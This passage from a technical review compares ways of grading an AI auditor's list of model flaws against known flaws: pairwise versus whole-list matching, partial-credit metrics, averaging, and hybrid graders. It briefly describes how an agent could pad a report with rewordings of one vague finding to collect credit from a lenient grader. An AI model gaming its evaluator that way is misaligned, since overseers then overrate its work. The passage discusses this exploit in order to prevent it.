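Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models can count the items in a short list. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for only the number of items. Accuracy on lists of common English words ranged from 30% to 86%. Qwen 2.5 32B was always right on lists of ten words but almost always wrong on lists of eleven, tending to answer twelve.

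The right count was usually available inside the network even when the model's answer was wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts the count from the network's internal values just before it answers. The probe recovered the right count for 85% to 96% of the wrong answers, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled counts. But a probe trained only on lists of up to ten items predicted about ten for every longer list, so these results don't show that the model holds a count that works at any length.

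By contrast, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *The Position Curse* that Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time and the 9-billion-parameter model 100%. But these models were poor at finding items by counting back from the end. On lists of 20, the larger model found the right item 84% of the time when the position was counted from the start, but only 16% when it was counted from the end. Even Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning, was wrong in 27% of attempts to name the second-to-last of four letters.

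The two results are compatible. *The Position Curse* used newer models and put three worked examples in every prompt, and either difference could explain the better counting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that a model may internally label each item with its position as it reads a list. The last item's label would then be the length of the list, so the model could count by reading off that label. Ait Hou and colleagues' models may have had the same information and lost it while producing the answer.

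Finding the third item from the end of a list of 20 takes more work, because no item has the label "third from the end". The model has to know that the list has 20 items, calculate 20 − 3 + 1 = 18, and find item 18. It can therefore count the list correctly and still pick the wrong item.

Both weaknesses shrink when the model can write before answering. Ait Hou and colleagues had three of their models list the items first, and accuracy rose to at least 97%. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 63% to 94% on the position tasks. Even more simply, an evaluator grading lists can number the items, so that the model doesn't have to work out positions, and use software to count them.

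Language models count less accurately when they have to ignore some of the items. Dai and Fan mainly tested sequences of identical symbols, where 205 models typically lost count after about 50 and none got past 627. When six open-weight models had to count one symbol among others and answer immediately, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even for counts they could handle when all the symbols were identical. This resembles counting the matches in a report with many extra items. But findings in a report have distinct wording, so a model can list the matches as it goes, which is impossible with identical symbols.

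A miscount can change the score even when every match is right. If a grader finds the auditor's two matches but counts three findings instead of four, F1 rises from 4/7 (0.57) to 4/6 (0.67).

### How surrounding text changes a score

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, measured how much the text around a difference affects a similarity score. They asked seven models to rate the similarity of two Wikipedia passages from 0 to 100. They had changed one sentence in one of the passages by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, and left the rest identical.

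When the original text surrounded the altered sentence, its position hardly mattered for most of the newer models. For the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash, average scores differed by at most about one point between alterations in the first half and alterations in the second. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalised early alterations more, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively. Part of this difference came from the prompt, since Gemma's largest gap fell from 6.0 points to 0.9 when Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of what different score ranges meant.

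The neighbouring sentences had a more consistent effect. When Aksoy and colleagues surrounded the altered sentence with text on an unrelated topic, scores rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. This is probably because related text can contradict the altered sentence. For example, a claim that an airport is not busy conflicts with a passage about its role as a major hub, but not with one about a film.

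Longer passages also received higher scores for the same alteration. Those scores may be reasonable, since two passages that share 18 of 19 sentences are similar. But they make a similarity score a poor way to compare long lists when one wrong item matters. The same score can also mean different things from different models. In passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or higher, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high.

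These results show that a model's score for a fixed difference can depend on the text around it. But the scores are for whole passages, so they don't directly show that a model would judge the pair "flatters the user" and "praises the user too much" differently on a longer list.

### What separate scoring guarantees

Pair-by-pair grading rules out this kind of influence. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the reference items and $c_1, \dots, c_m$ the candidate items. If the grader sees only two items at a time, every score has the form

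$$s(i,j) = f(r_i, c_j)$$

Adding a finding $c_{m+1}$ adds one column to the table of scores, with the entries $f(r_1, c_{m+1}), \dots, f(r_n, c_{m+1})$. No other entry changes. Reordering the findings moves the columns around but leaves the numbers in them alone. In whole-list grading, the score has the form

$$s(i,j) = g(r_i, c_j;\, R, C)$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the complete lists in their given order. A new finding changes $C$, so it can change the score of every pair.

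Separate scoring also limits how far one extra item can move the result. Suppose an algorithm finds the largest possible number of one-to-one matches, $k$. After the auditor adds a finding, all the old pairs are still valid, so the number of matches can't fall. It can't rise by more than one either, because removing the new finding from any new set of pairs breaks at most one of them. F1 therefore becomes either

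$$\frac{2k}{m+n+1} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{2(k+1)}{m+n+1}$$

Adding a distractor to the auditor's report changes F1 from 4/7 to either 4/8, which is correct, or 6/8, if the grader falsely matches the distractor with the data leak. Measured recall can stay the same or rise, but it can't fall. With a whole-list grader, recall can also fall, because the grader might miss both real matches after a single addition.

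The same holds for a language model that sees one pair per call, so this advantage isn't specific to embedding models. Some common shortcuts remove the guarantee. If a language model receives ten pairs in one prompt to save money, one pair can affect the score of another. An embedding model loses the guarantee if the evaluator subtracts the list's average vector from every item, since each new item changes the average. With a language model, random variation between calls can also change a score even when the lists stay the same.

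The guarantee covers only consistency, and a consistent grader can still be wrong. Splitting up the work can also add errors. In one test, Aksoy and colleagues had Gemma turn each passage into a set of short factual statements, and software counted exact matches between the two sets. Two identical copies of a passage should score 100, but they averaged 58 because the model worded the same facts differently each time.

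### An experiment to separate the model from the layout

Four graders would show whether the kind of model or the layout matters more:

| | Scores each pair separately | Compares the lists as wholes |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedding model** | One cosine per pair, then an assignment algorithm | One vector for each entire list, then one cosine |
| **Language model** | One yes or no per pair, then the same algorithm | One call that returns a numbered matching |

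All four would grade the same lists, first without distractors, then with 5, 20 and 50. Recall is the best outcome to measure because distractors don't change its true value. True F1 falls as distractors are added, so errors in F1 can shrink just because the values are smaller.

Let $D$ be the increase in a grader's average recall error when the experimenter adds 20 distractors. Comparing a language model that reads whole lists with an embedding model that scores pairs mixes two effects:

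$$D_{\text{LM, whole}} - D_{\text{emb, pairs}} = \underbrace{\left(D_{\text{LM, whole}} - D_{\text{LM, pairs}}\right)}_{\text{effect of the layout}} + \underbrace{\left(D_{\text{LM, pairs}} - D_{\text{emb, pairs}}\right)}_{\text{effect of the model}}$$

Suppose 20 distractors raise the error of the whole-list language model by 0.15, the pair-by-pair language model by 0.04, and the embedding model by 0.05. The embedding model's error would rise by 0.10 less than the whole-list model's. The change in layout from whole-list to pair-by-pair would account for 0.11 of that difference, and the change of model would account for −0.01, slightly in the language model's favour. The hypothesis about small embedding models would be supported only if the effect of the model were clearly positive.

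The remaining grader turns each list into one vector and doesn't match items, so its recall can't be measured. The experimenter could instead check how well each of the four graders ranks lists whose true F1 is known. If the embedding model also does much worse on whole lists, that would be further evidence that the layout matters.

The experimenter should set the match threshold on lists outside the test, since a threshold chosen on the test lists would favour the embedding model. Some distractors should be unrelated to the known flaws and others should closely resemble them, because a grader might handle only the unrelated ones well. Each list should appear in several random orders. Reordering should not change the pair-by-pair graders' scores, apart from random variation between calls, so any larger change in the whole-list scores would show how much order matters.

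To help explain a failure of whole-list grading, one more condition could have the language model judge one pair per call, with both full lists in the prompt as background. If distractors hurt this grader as much as the whole-list grader, the other items in the prompt are probably the cause. If they don't, the model can judge a pair with other items present, and the difficulty is making many judgments in one call.

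## Giving partial credit

After pairing the items, a grader has to turn the pairs into a score. Partial credit can mean credit for a list that is partly complete, as when the auditor finds two of three known flaws, or for an item that is partly right. For example, if the developer's first flaw is "invents citations in medical answers" and the auditor reports only "invents citations", the finding is true but leaves out where the problem occurs.

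F1 already gives credit for a partly complete list. With $k$ full matches between $m$ findings and $n$ known flaws, it is $2k/(m+n)$. To allow for partly right items as well, the grader gives each matched pair a credit $c_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and the sum of these credits replaces $k$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum c_{ij}}{m+n}$$

If the auditor gets full credit for flattery and half credit for citations, the total credit is 1.5 and F1 falls from 4/7 (0.57) to 3/7 (0.43). Three half-right findings would also give 0.43. To show whether the auditor found few flaws or described many of them loosely, an evaluator should report the numbers of full and partial matches next to F1.

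### Full credit or proportional credit

Research on machine translation has the clearest rules for crediting partly right items. In one common task, a system marks the stretches of a translation that contain errors, and researchers compare these *spans* with those a professional marked. Spans are positions in a text, so software can measure exactly how much two of them overlap.

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, compare several ways to score such lists, all with one-to-one assignment. Exact match gives credit only when two spans start and end at the same characters. Match with partial overlap (MP) gives full credit to any pair that shares a minimum number of characters, often just one. Match with partial overlap and partial credit (MPP) gives credit in proportion to the overlap. For a marked span $\hat{s}$ and a true span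 $s$, the credits towards precision and recall are

$$p(\hat{s},s) = \frac{|\hat{s}\cap s|}{|\hat{s}|} \qquad r(\hat{s},s) = \frac{|\hat{s}\cap s|}{|s|}$$

where the bars count characters. The overall scores are

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum p(\hat{s},s) \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum r(\hat{s},s)$$

with the sums running over the matched pairs. F1 is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$, as usual.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) contains a real example. A person marked 60 characters, a second annotation of the same text covered 40, and the two overlapped on 34. Exact match gives this pair no credit and MP gives it full credit. Under MPP, precision is 34/40 (0.85), recall is 34/60 (0.57) and F1 is 0.68.

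MP and MPP can also disagree about which system is better. Suppose a translation reads "Take two tablets every day with a glass of water", and the only error is "two", which should be "three". Here is how four systems would score:

| What the system marks | F1 under MP | F1 under MPP |
|---|---|---|
| "two" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "two" and, wrongly, "glass" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "two tablets" | 1.00 | 0.43 |
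| The whole sentence | 1.00 | 0.12 |

MP gives a perfect score to a system that marks the whole sentence, which doesn't help anyone find the error. But MPP ranks "two tablets" below the answer with a false alarm, although most readers would say "two tablets" identifies the error well enough.

Perrella and colleagues tested the first problem by taking errors that four language models had marked and stretching the spans at both ends. As the spans grew, the models' MP scores rose and their MPP scores fell. Exact-match scores dropped almost to zero after a small change. The researchers therefore recommend MPP. The choice of metric also greatly affected how real systems ranked. One of the 13 systems came eleventh under exact match, third under MP and fifth under MPP.

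The second problem matters more to Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*. They had language models mark errors in 600 translations from English into Russian, then compared their marks with those of expert linguists. Under MPP, precision fell by 14.3 to 19.5 points for the three models they compared, but by only 5.7 points for an expert measured against the other experts. The models' recall barely changed, which suggests that the models found the right places but marked too much text around them.

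| Who marked the errors | F1 under MP | F1 under MPP |
|---|---|---|
| Expert linguist | 45.5% | about 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | about 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3% | 36.8% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the reported changes in precision and recall.) All three models score higher than the expert under MP and lower under MPP. Popov and colleagues keep MP as their main measure because they care most about whether a system identified the error. As a check, they used GPT-5.4 to match annotations that describe the same error, whatever their boundaries. The expert then scored 53.1%, about level with the models' 51.7% to 54.1%. But GPT-5.4 was also one of the systems compared, so it may have favoured its own way of describing errors.

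In audits of AI models, identifying the flaw usually matters most, which favors something like MP. But giving full credit for any overlap in meaning would reward vague findings such as "behaves badly towards users", just as MP rewards stretched spans.

### Proportional credit for meaning

An evaluator can give partial credit for a description of a flaw by splitting it into parts, since descriptions can't usefully be compared character by character. Suppose the actual flaw is "invents citations in medical answers", which has two parts, a behaviour and a setting. If the auditor reports only "invents citations", the report is true but covers one of the two parts, so it gets a credit of 1 towards precision and 1/2 towards recall. If the auditor reports "invents citations in medical and legal answers" and the legal part is false, the report gets 2/3 towards precision, because two of its three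 parts are true, and 1 towards recall, because it covers the whole flaw.

Counting parts equally can give vague descriptions too much credit. "Has problems in medical answers" would also earn 1 and 1/2, although it tells the developer very little. A reasonable fix is to require the behaviour to match before giving any credit for the setting.

Flaws can also differ in importance. The annual Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2026), chose a version of MPP as the main measure for its error-detection task, with a weight of 1 for major errors and 0.25 for minor ones. This version also gives less credit when the system and the human annotator disagree about severity. If the developer rates invented citations and leaked data as major flaws and flattery as minor, the auditor, who missed the leak, has a recall of 1.25/2.25, or 0.56, compared with 0.67 without weights.

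### Averaging over many lists

An evaluator who grades many lists also has to decide how to combine the scores. *Macro-averaging* computes F1 for each list and takes the mean. *Micro-averaging* pools the items from all lists and computes F1 once. The two methods can give opposite results when some reference lists are empty, because an empty candidate list scores a perfect 1 against an empty reference list.

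Suppose an auditor examines ten models. Five have no known flaws, and five have four known flaws each. The auditor reports two real flaws and two false ones for each flawed model, and one false flaw for each clean model. Its macro-averaged F1 is 0.25. A second auditor that reports nothing gets 0.50, because it is right about the five clean models. With micro-averaging, the first auditor scores 0.44 and the second scores 0.

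Perrella and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in their test sets contained no errors. When they randomly deleted some of the errors that language models had marked, the macro-averaged scores rose and the micro-averaged scores fell. A developer who used macro-averaging to choose an auditor might therefore pick one that rarely reports anything.

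F1 also can't distinguish between answers that earn no credit. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that an answer with one wrong character and an answer with a long wrong span both score zero. Likewise, an auditor who reports one false finding and an auditor who reports fifty would both get an F1 of 0, although the second wastes far more of the developer's time.

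### Language models as exam graders

Exams offer the best evidence on how well language models give partial credit, because teachers have long had rules for it. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026) used a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had independently graded each student's code out of 35 points. The language models graded one question per call, with a reference solution and a list of the points available for each part. Habibullah and colleagues tried 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings.

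The best combination used Gemini 3 Flash. Its totals differed from the mean of the two human graders' totals by 1.64 points on average, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison favours the model because the mean of two graders' totals is less noisy than either total alone. In a paired test designed to correct for this, the model still did better than a human grader by about half a point.

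The results were very sensitive to the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble that told the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and to "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With this preamble, 14 of 17 open-weights models had an average error of at least 8 points, the study's limit for usable grading. Three of them gave nearly every student zero.

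Part of the increase in error comes from the instruction itself. The human graders gave partial credit, so a model that follows an instruction to withhold it will give marks further from theirs. But that can't explain zeros for a whole class whose average mark was about 26 out of 35.

The preamble's ban on partial credit and its instruction to give the minimum score caused the low scores more than its harsh tone did. When the preamble said "FAIR" instead of "HARSH" but kept those two sentences, Mistral Small 24B still gave almost no points. Habibullah and colleagues then tested the two sentences separately on three models. The ban on partial credit alone made two of them stop grading. The third, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, was affected more by the instruction to give the minimum score.

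One possible explanation is that the ban contradicts the rest of the prompt, which lists points for each part of a task. Habibullah and colleagues read the model's explanations for submissions that received zero in two of the runs. In 20% of these cases in one run and 43% in the other, the model had listed partial points and then returned a score of 0. Software that added up the listed points would have avoided those zeros. But this conflict probably explains only part of the damage. When they removed the list of points, which should have removed the conflict, the strict preamble did even more damage in all five model families they tested.

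Leading closed models were much less affected. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, so both stayed in the usable range. (Gemini 3.1 Pro was the steadiest, going from 1.86 to 2.75.)

On a second exam, a machine learning test taken by 1,038 students, the same preamble made ten of the open-weights models worse and seven better. Most of the 17 had been too generous on this exam, and the preamble offset that. Such an improvement is fragile because it depends on two errors cancelling out. Extra training on only about 3,900 graded examples was more reliable. After that training, five small open models agreed with the human graders at least as well as another human would, and the harsh preambles changed their average error by at most 0.32 points.

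In list grading, the instructions should be consistent with the output format. An evaluator who doesn't want partial credit should ask for a yes or no on each pair, rather than a graded score with the middle values forbidden.

### Lower error, worse ranking

A more generous prompt can bring scores closer to human marks without making the grader better at telling strong work from weak. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations grade about 28 discrete mathematics exams under a strict policy and a liberal one. The strict policy required complete justifications, while the liberal one also rewarded valid ideas with imperfect notation or wording.

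All six configurations had smaller errors under the liberal policy. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00. But the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58, the best in the study, to 0.34.

One grader's scores can be closer to the correct ones than another's and still rank the students wrongly. Suppose two students deserve 80 and 60. A strict grader gives them 60 and 40, which is 20 points too low for each but in the right order. A liberal grader gives them 70 and 72. Its errors are only 10 and 12 points, but it ranks the weaker student first.

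The study is too small to establish that liberal grading harms rankings. With 28 exams, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, which includes 0.34. The improvement in error is also less impressive than it looks, because Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after early results seemed too harsh. Still, an evaluator should check errors and rankings separately, because a developer needs the right order to compare two auditors but accurate scores to decide whether an audit was thorough enough.

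### Where "partly right" begins

In 2024, language models were much better at rejecting wrong answers than partly right ones. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark trivia answers as correct or incorrect, with no score in between. The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

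| What was wrong with the answer | Example | GPT-4 Turbo caught | Llama 3 70B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many names | James I added | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few names | Only four names | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Not specific enough | "Edward" instead of "Edward VI" | 33.9% | 23.3% |

The graders did fairly well with incomplete lists and lists with extra names, but accepted most vague answers. Even these old models rejected about nine in ten lists with extra names, which is some evidence against the hypothesis that language models can't handle extra items. That figure is rough, because such lists made up less than 3% of the answers. The low scores on vague answers may partly reflect a strict standard, since many people would accept "Edward" in a list of Tudor monarchs.

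None of the newer studies repeats this breakdown. The exam results suggest that the best models can now give partial credit about as consistently as people when they have a detailed marking scheme. With looser scales, graders still disagree about the middle scores.

*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade answers to questions about Chinese essays on a scale from 0 to 3. The model was given a list of claims that a good answer should make. One person also scored 200 of the answers, and most disagreements with the model were between 1 and 2. These disagreements remain when the scale is reduced to right or wrong, because the dividing line also falls between 1 and 2. On the reduced scale, the person and the model agreed 82% of the time.

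The scale also mixes two kinds of fault. A 2 can mean the answer left out something minor, or that it covered nearly everything but added irrelevant content. A list grader using a scale like this could give the same score to an auditor that missed a flaw and one that reported an extra item.

Wu and colleagues also had two language models, Qwen3.5 397B and GPT-4o mini, score the same set of answers. The two scores were within one point of each other 98.6% of the time. That is easy to reach on a four-level scale, where a grader that always answered 2 would be within one point of every score except 0. A rank correlation of 0.74 shows that the models also tended to rank the answers similarly. But after conversion to a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o mini's scores were 10.5 points higher on average, so the two models' scores aren't interchangeable.

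Graders can disagree even about whether an answer is partly right at all. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *IDP-Bench*, tested whether language models notice when sharing one person's data exposes other people. Some of the answers were lists, and two grading models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, could flag any of them as a partial match. Here are the shares they flagged among one small model's answers:

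| Question | Llama as grader | Qwen as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Who else does the data concern? | 19.4% | 17.7% |
| What would it reveal about them? | 23.3% | 46.8% |

This is the largest gap among the eight models in the study, and for some models the two graders nearly agreed on both questions. The pattern makes sense because the first question asks for people, who are easy to tell apart, while the second asks for descriptions, which can be more or less specific. An auditor's findings are more like the descriptions.

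A partial match in *IDP-Bench* can mean missing items, extra items or both, so the rates don't show which kind of error was more common. Hussain and colleagues leave partial matches out of their main results and count each answer as correct or incorrect. Both their graders are from 2024, and current models might agree more often.

### Why a cosine isn't a percentage

The cosine an embedding model returns for a pair doesn't measure how much of an item is correct, so a cosine of 0.6 doesn't justify 60% credit. Typical cosines also differ between models, and using the closely bunched scores in Jiang's study as partial credit would make almost every research idea look more than 90% right.

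A good match can also lose credit. With the auditor's invented similarity scores, "makes up references" would earn only 0.82 for matching "invents citations", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

Negation and numbers cause worse errors. Imagine a very simple embedding model that gives every word its own vector, at right angles to all the others, and adds up the vectors. "The model reveals private data" has five words, and "The model never reveals private data" has the same five plus one more. Their cosine is

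$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.91$$

The two sentences contradict each other, but credit based on the cosine would be 91%. If a grader compared "Refuses 5 of 100 harmless requests" with a true finding of 50 in 100, only one of the six words would differ, so the cosine would still be 5/6, or 0.83. "Makes up references" and "invents citations" mean the same thing but would get 0 because they share no words.

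Real embedding models use context and recognise many paraphrases, so their scores are less extreme. They can still make the same kind of mistake, as they did with the flipped inequality sign in Rashid and Kellis's test.

A cosine is more useful for choosing which pairs to examine than as a direct measure of credit, since it can put likely matches near the top of a list. An evaluator can also convert cosines to credit by having people grade a sample of pairs and averaging the credit they give at each level of similarity. If pairs with a cosine near 0.6 receive 0.2 on average, the grader can give similar pairs 0.2 instead of 0.6.

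This corrects the scale but can't separate pairs with the same cosine. Suppose half of the pairs with a cosine near 0.86 are exact paraphrases, which deserve full credit, and the other half are contradictions, which deserve none. The average credit is 0.5, which is wrong for every pair.

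## Splitting the work between models and a matching algorithm

A hybrid grader, which leaves the pairing and counting to software, could handle the auditor's report like this:

1. A language model splits the report into separate findings.
2. An embedding model measures how similar each finding is to each known flaw, and software keeps the three most similar findings for each flaw. These pairs are the *shortlist*.
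3. A language model answers yes or no for each shortlisted pair.
4. An assignment algorithm pairs findings with flaws, using each at most once.
5. Software counts the pairs and the leftovers and computes precision, recall and F1.

The second step only saves money, so a grader for short lists can skip it.

### What can go wrong at each step

In the first step, the model can split the text too finely. If it turns "praises the user too much" into "praises weak essays" and "praises bad ideas", only one of these can match "flatters the user", and the other lowers precision. The model can also add a finding that isn't in the report.

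The second step is the most dangerous, because no later step can recover a match that the shortlist leaves out. Suppose the auditor also reports that the model "formats citations badly", "omits citations" and "repeats citations". An embedding model that favours shared words might rank all three above "makes up references" as matches for "invents citations". The language model would correctly reject the three, but the right finding would not be on the shortlist. The grader would then count a missed flaw and an extra finding, which would lower both recall and precision.

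When every pair is scored separately, an additional finding can't reduce the number of matches. With a shortlist of fixed size, it can, because it may take the right finding's place. The embedding model's shortlist could therefore make a hybrid grader worse as extra items accumulate, even if the language model never made a mistake.

On Rashid and Kellis's heavily disguised maths problems, the embedding model's top ten left out the right match almost half the time, though ordinary findings should be easier to match. An evaluator can measure the loss by having the language model judge every pair in a few reports and counting how many of its matches the shortlist would have dropped. Keeping every pair above a low similarity score, instead of a fixed number per flaw, prevents extra findings from pushing the right one off the shortlist.

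In the third step, cutting the shortlist from 30 findings per flaw to three removes nine tenths of the calls to the language model, but a smaller share of the false matches. The model would have rejected most of the removed pairs anyway, and the lookalikes that cause most false matches stay on the shortlist.

The assignment algorithm can't detect the model's wrong answers. If it maximizes the number of matches, it will use an incorrect "yes" whenever that adds a match. The final count is exact, but it depends on the evaluator's rule for repeats.

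### Matching security flaws

Conde and colleagues built a hybrid grader for penetration tests, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Three AI agents attacked three deliberately insecure web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities in total. Two of the agents list their findings. The third, PentAGI, writes a report, so one language model extracts the findings and another checks that the report supports each one.

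The grader uses GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare every finding with every known vulnerability in the application and decide whether they are the same. The model may match one finding to several vulnerabilities, because reports are often too vague to tell similar ones apart. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the largest possible one-to-one matching.

Letting the model name several matches for a finding helps when the finding is broad. For example, "tells users what they want to hear" fits both flattery and deference. If the model had to choose one flaw, it might choose flattery even when another finding already covers flattery, and deference would get no credit. If it can name both, the algorithm can match the broad finding to deference and the other finding to flattery.

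An agent can exploit the same leniency. Suppose an application has five known flaws that expose data to the wrong users, and the agent reports "users can see data they shouldn't" in five different wordings. If the model accepts every pairing of finding and flaw, the algorithm can credit all five flaws. The one-to-one rule doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a single finding from earning credit more than once. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts review known vulnerabilities that repeatedly match several findings, and rewrite the entries that are too general.

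The grader counts a finding as a true positive if the algorithm paired it, a duplicate if the model matched it but the algorithm left it unpaired, and a false positive if the model matched it to nothing. Duplicates don't lower precision, so the auditor's original report would get an F1 of 0.67 instead of 0.57.

Security researchers tested the grader on 50 findings. Half described 25 different known vulnerabilities, and the other half were false, so they had no correct match. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model that is given one pair at a time, misclassified only about one finding per run, by treating a real one as a duplicate. Each application has at least 20 known vulnerabilities, so the 25 false findings created at least 500 chances for a false match, and the model apparently made none. If those chances were independent, its false-match rate per pair is probably below 0.6%.

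The 50 findings included no real duplicates, which made the test easier. The results are counts of findings in each group, so a match with the wrong vulnerability could have gone unnoticed.

### Matching findings in X-ray and CT reports

RadMatch, by Corbière and colleagues, compares an AI-written radiology report with a radiologist's report. It uses software for checking and counting but leaves the matching to a language model:

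1. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, reads each report separately, splits it into findings and rates how urgent each one is.
2. One call receives both lists and returns groups of matching findings.
3. Software checks that every finding is in a group or among the leftovers and that the model hasn't invented any. If the check fails, the model tries again, up to twice.
4. Fixed rules compare details such as left and right, and the model grades the rest, such as severity and diagnosis.
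5. Software counts the errors that matter clinically, which RadMatch calls significant.

MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, often failed the check in the third step. When the retries fail too, RadMatch keeps the valid matches and treats every finding that the model left out as unmatched. With this model, RadMatch counted an average of 11 errors per CT report, compared with 2.2 to 2.9 with stronger models. An evaluator who saw only the score would blame the reports for the grader's formatting errors, so a hybrid grader should also report how often its checks fail.

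Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. They confirmed 98.5% of its matching decisions and 93.6% of the errors it had counted. RadMatch mainly overcounted significant errors. Of 100 errors it called significant, the radiologists kept 75 as significant, downgraded 21 and rejected four. They upgraded only ten that it had called insignificant. The radiologists saw RadMatch's decisions before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree.

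Corbière and colleagues also had Gemma look for causes in 20 X-ray reports where RadMatch and radiologists disagreed most. RadMatch overcounted in eleven of them. Gemma attributed five of these overcounts to harsh grading of a small difference and four to the first step, which had split one clinical judgment into several findings.

RadMatch's results varied little between runs on short reports. When Corbière and colleagues ran it four times with the same settings, the error count stayed the same for 99.5% of the report pairs in two X-ray benchmarks, but only 76% of the CT pairs. Across five runs, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by at most 0.017.

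RadMatch was also tested on reports with extra material. Repeating everything in an X-ray report added only 0.02 errors on average, because a repeated finding matches the same reference finding again. Adding vague claims of abnormalities added 2.3 errors per report. RadMatch's matching call reads both lists at once, so the second result is evidence against the idea that a language model stops noticing extra items when it reads a whole list. It doesn't show whether the model still found all the true matches.

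### Does splitting the work improve accuracy?

Corbière and colleagues compared RadMatch with a single call that asked Gemma for the number of significant errors. The table gives Kendall's tau between each method's counts and the radiologists' counts:

| Reports and errors counted | RadMatch | Single call | Between radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays (ReXVal), all errors | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
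| X-rays (RadEvalExpert), significant errors | 0.52 | 0.56 | – |
| X-rays (RadPref), all errors | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| CT scans, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| CT scans, all errors | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The single call did about as well on four of the five comparisons and clearly better on the last, but it may not have followed its instructions. On the CT reports, radiologists found an average of 0.77 significant errors and 2.64 total errors per report. RadMatch averaged 1.15 and the single call averaged 2.40. The single call therefore seems to have counted nearly every error, which would explain why it tracked the total so well. On RadEvalExpert, however, its average of 3.43 was closer to the radiologists' 3.94 than RadMatch's 2.18 was.

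The main benefit of splitting the work here is that it leaves a record. A radiologist who disputes a RadMatch score can look up the pair of findings behind each error, whereas the single call returns only a number.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested splitting on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. Three language models judged the same answers twice, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in a single call that returned a verdict for each criterion. RiceChem contains students' chemistry answers, and HealthBench contains chatbot replies to health questions. These are the changes in accuracy from using the whole rubric, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

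| Model | RiceChem | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.9 (−3.4 to +1.7) | +0.5 (−2.9 to +3.9) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.7 (−1.1 to +2.6) | +0.5 (−1.3 to +2.3) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +2.2 (−0.4 to +4.9) | +0.2 (−3.1 to +3.5) |

All six differences are small, and every interval includes zero. Results on seven other datasets were mixed. On essays by English learners, the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. On long answers to general questions, it lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points.

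Two layouts can be equally accurate but produce many different verdicts. Across all nine datasets, Luna's verdicts differed between the two layouts for 24% of the criteria. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical whole-rubric calls on a sample, 14% of Luna's verdicts changed. A developer who acts on individual matches would notice these differences, even if the average score stayed the same.

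The rubrics were also short, averaging 6.8 criteria per answer on RiceChem and 2.0 on HealthBench. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well whole-list grading works with 20 known flaws and 30 findings.

### What RAND means by "single rubric"

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared grading designs for the research organisation RAND and recommended the "single rubric" as the default. In this design, one call receives the entire rubric, not just one criterion, and returns a score. The split design, "list-of-items", uses one call per item, each returning 0 or 1, and adds up the results.

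They tried both designs on two biology benchmarks. BioTAQ has 48 written answers with checklists of 1 to 22 items, and TwistDNA has 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The table gives the average difference from experts' scores as a share of the scale, so lower is better:

| Model | BioTAQ, one call | BioTAQ, call per item | TwistDNA, one call | TwistDNA, call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
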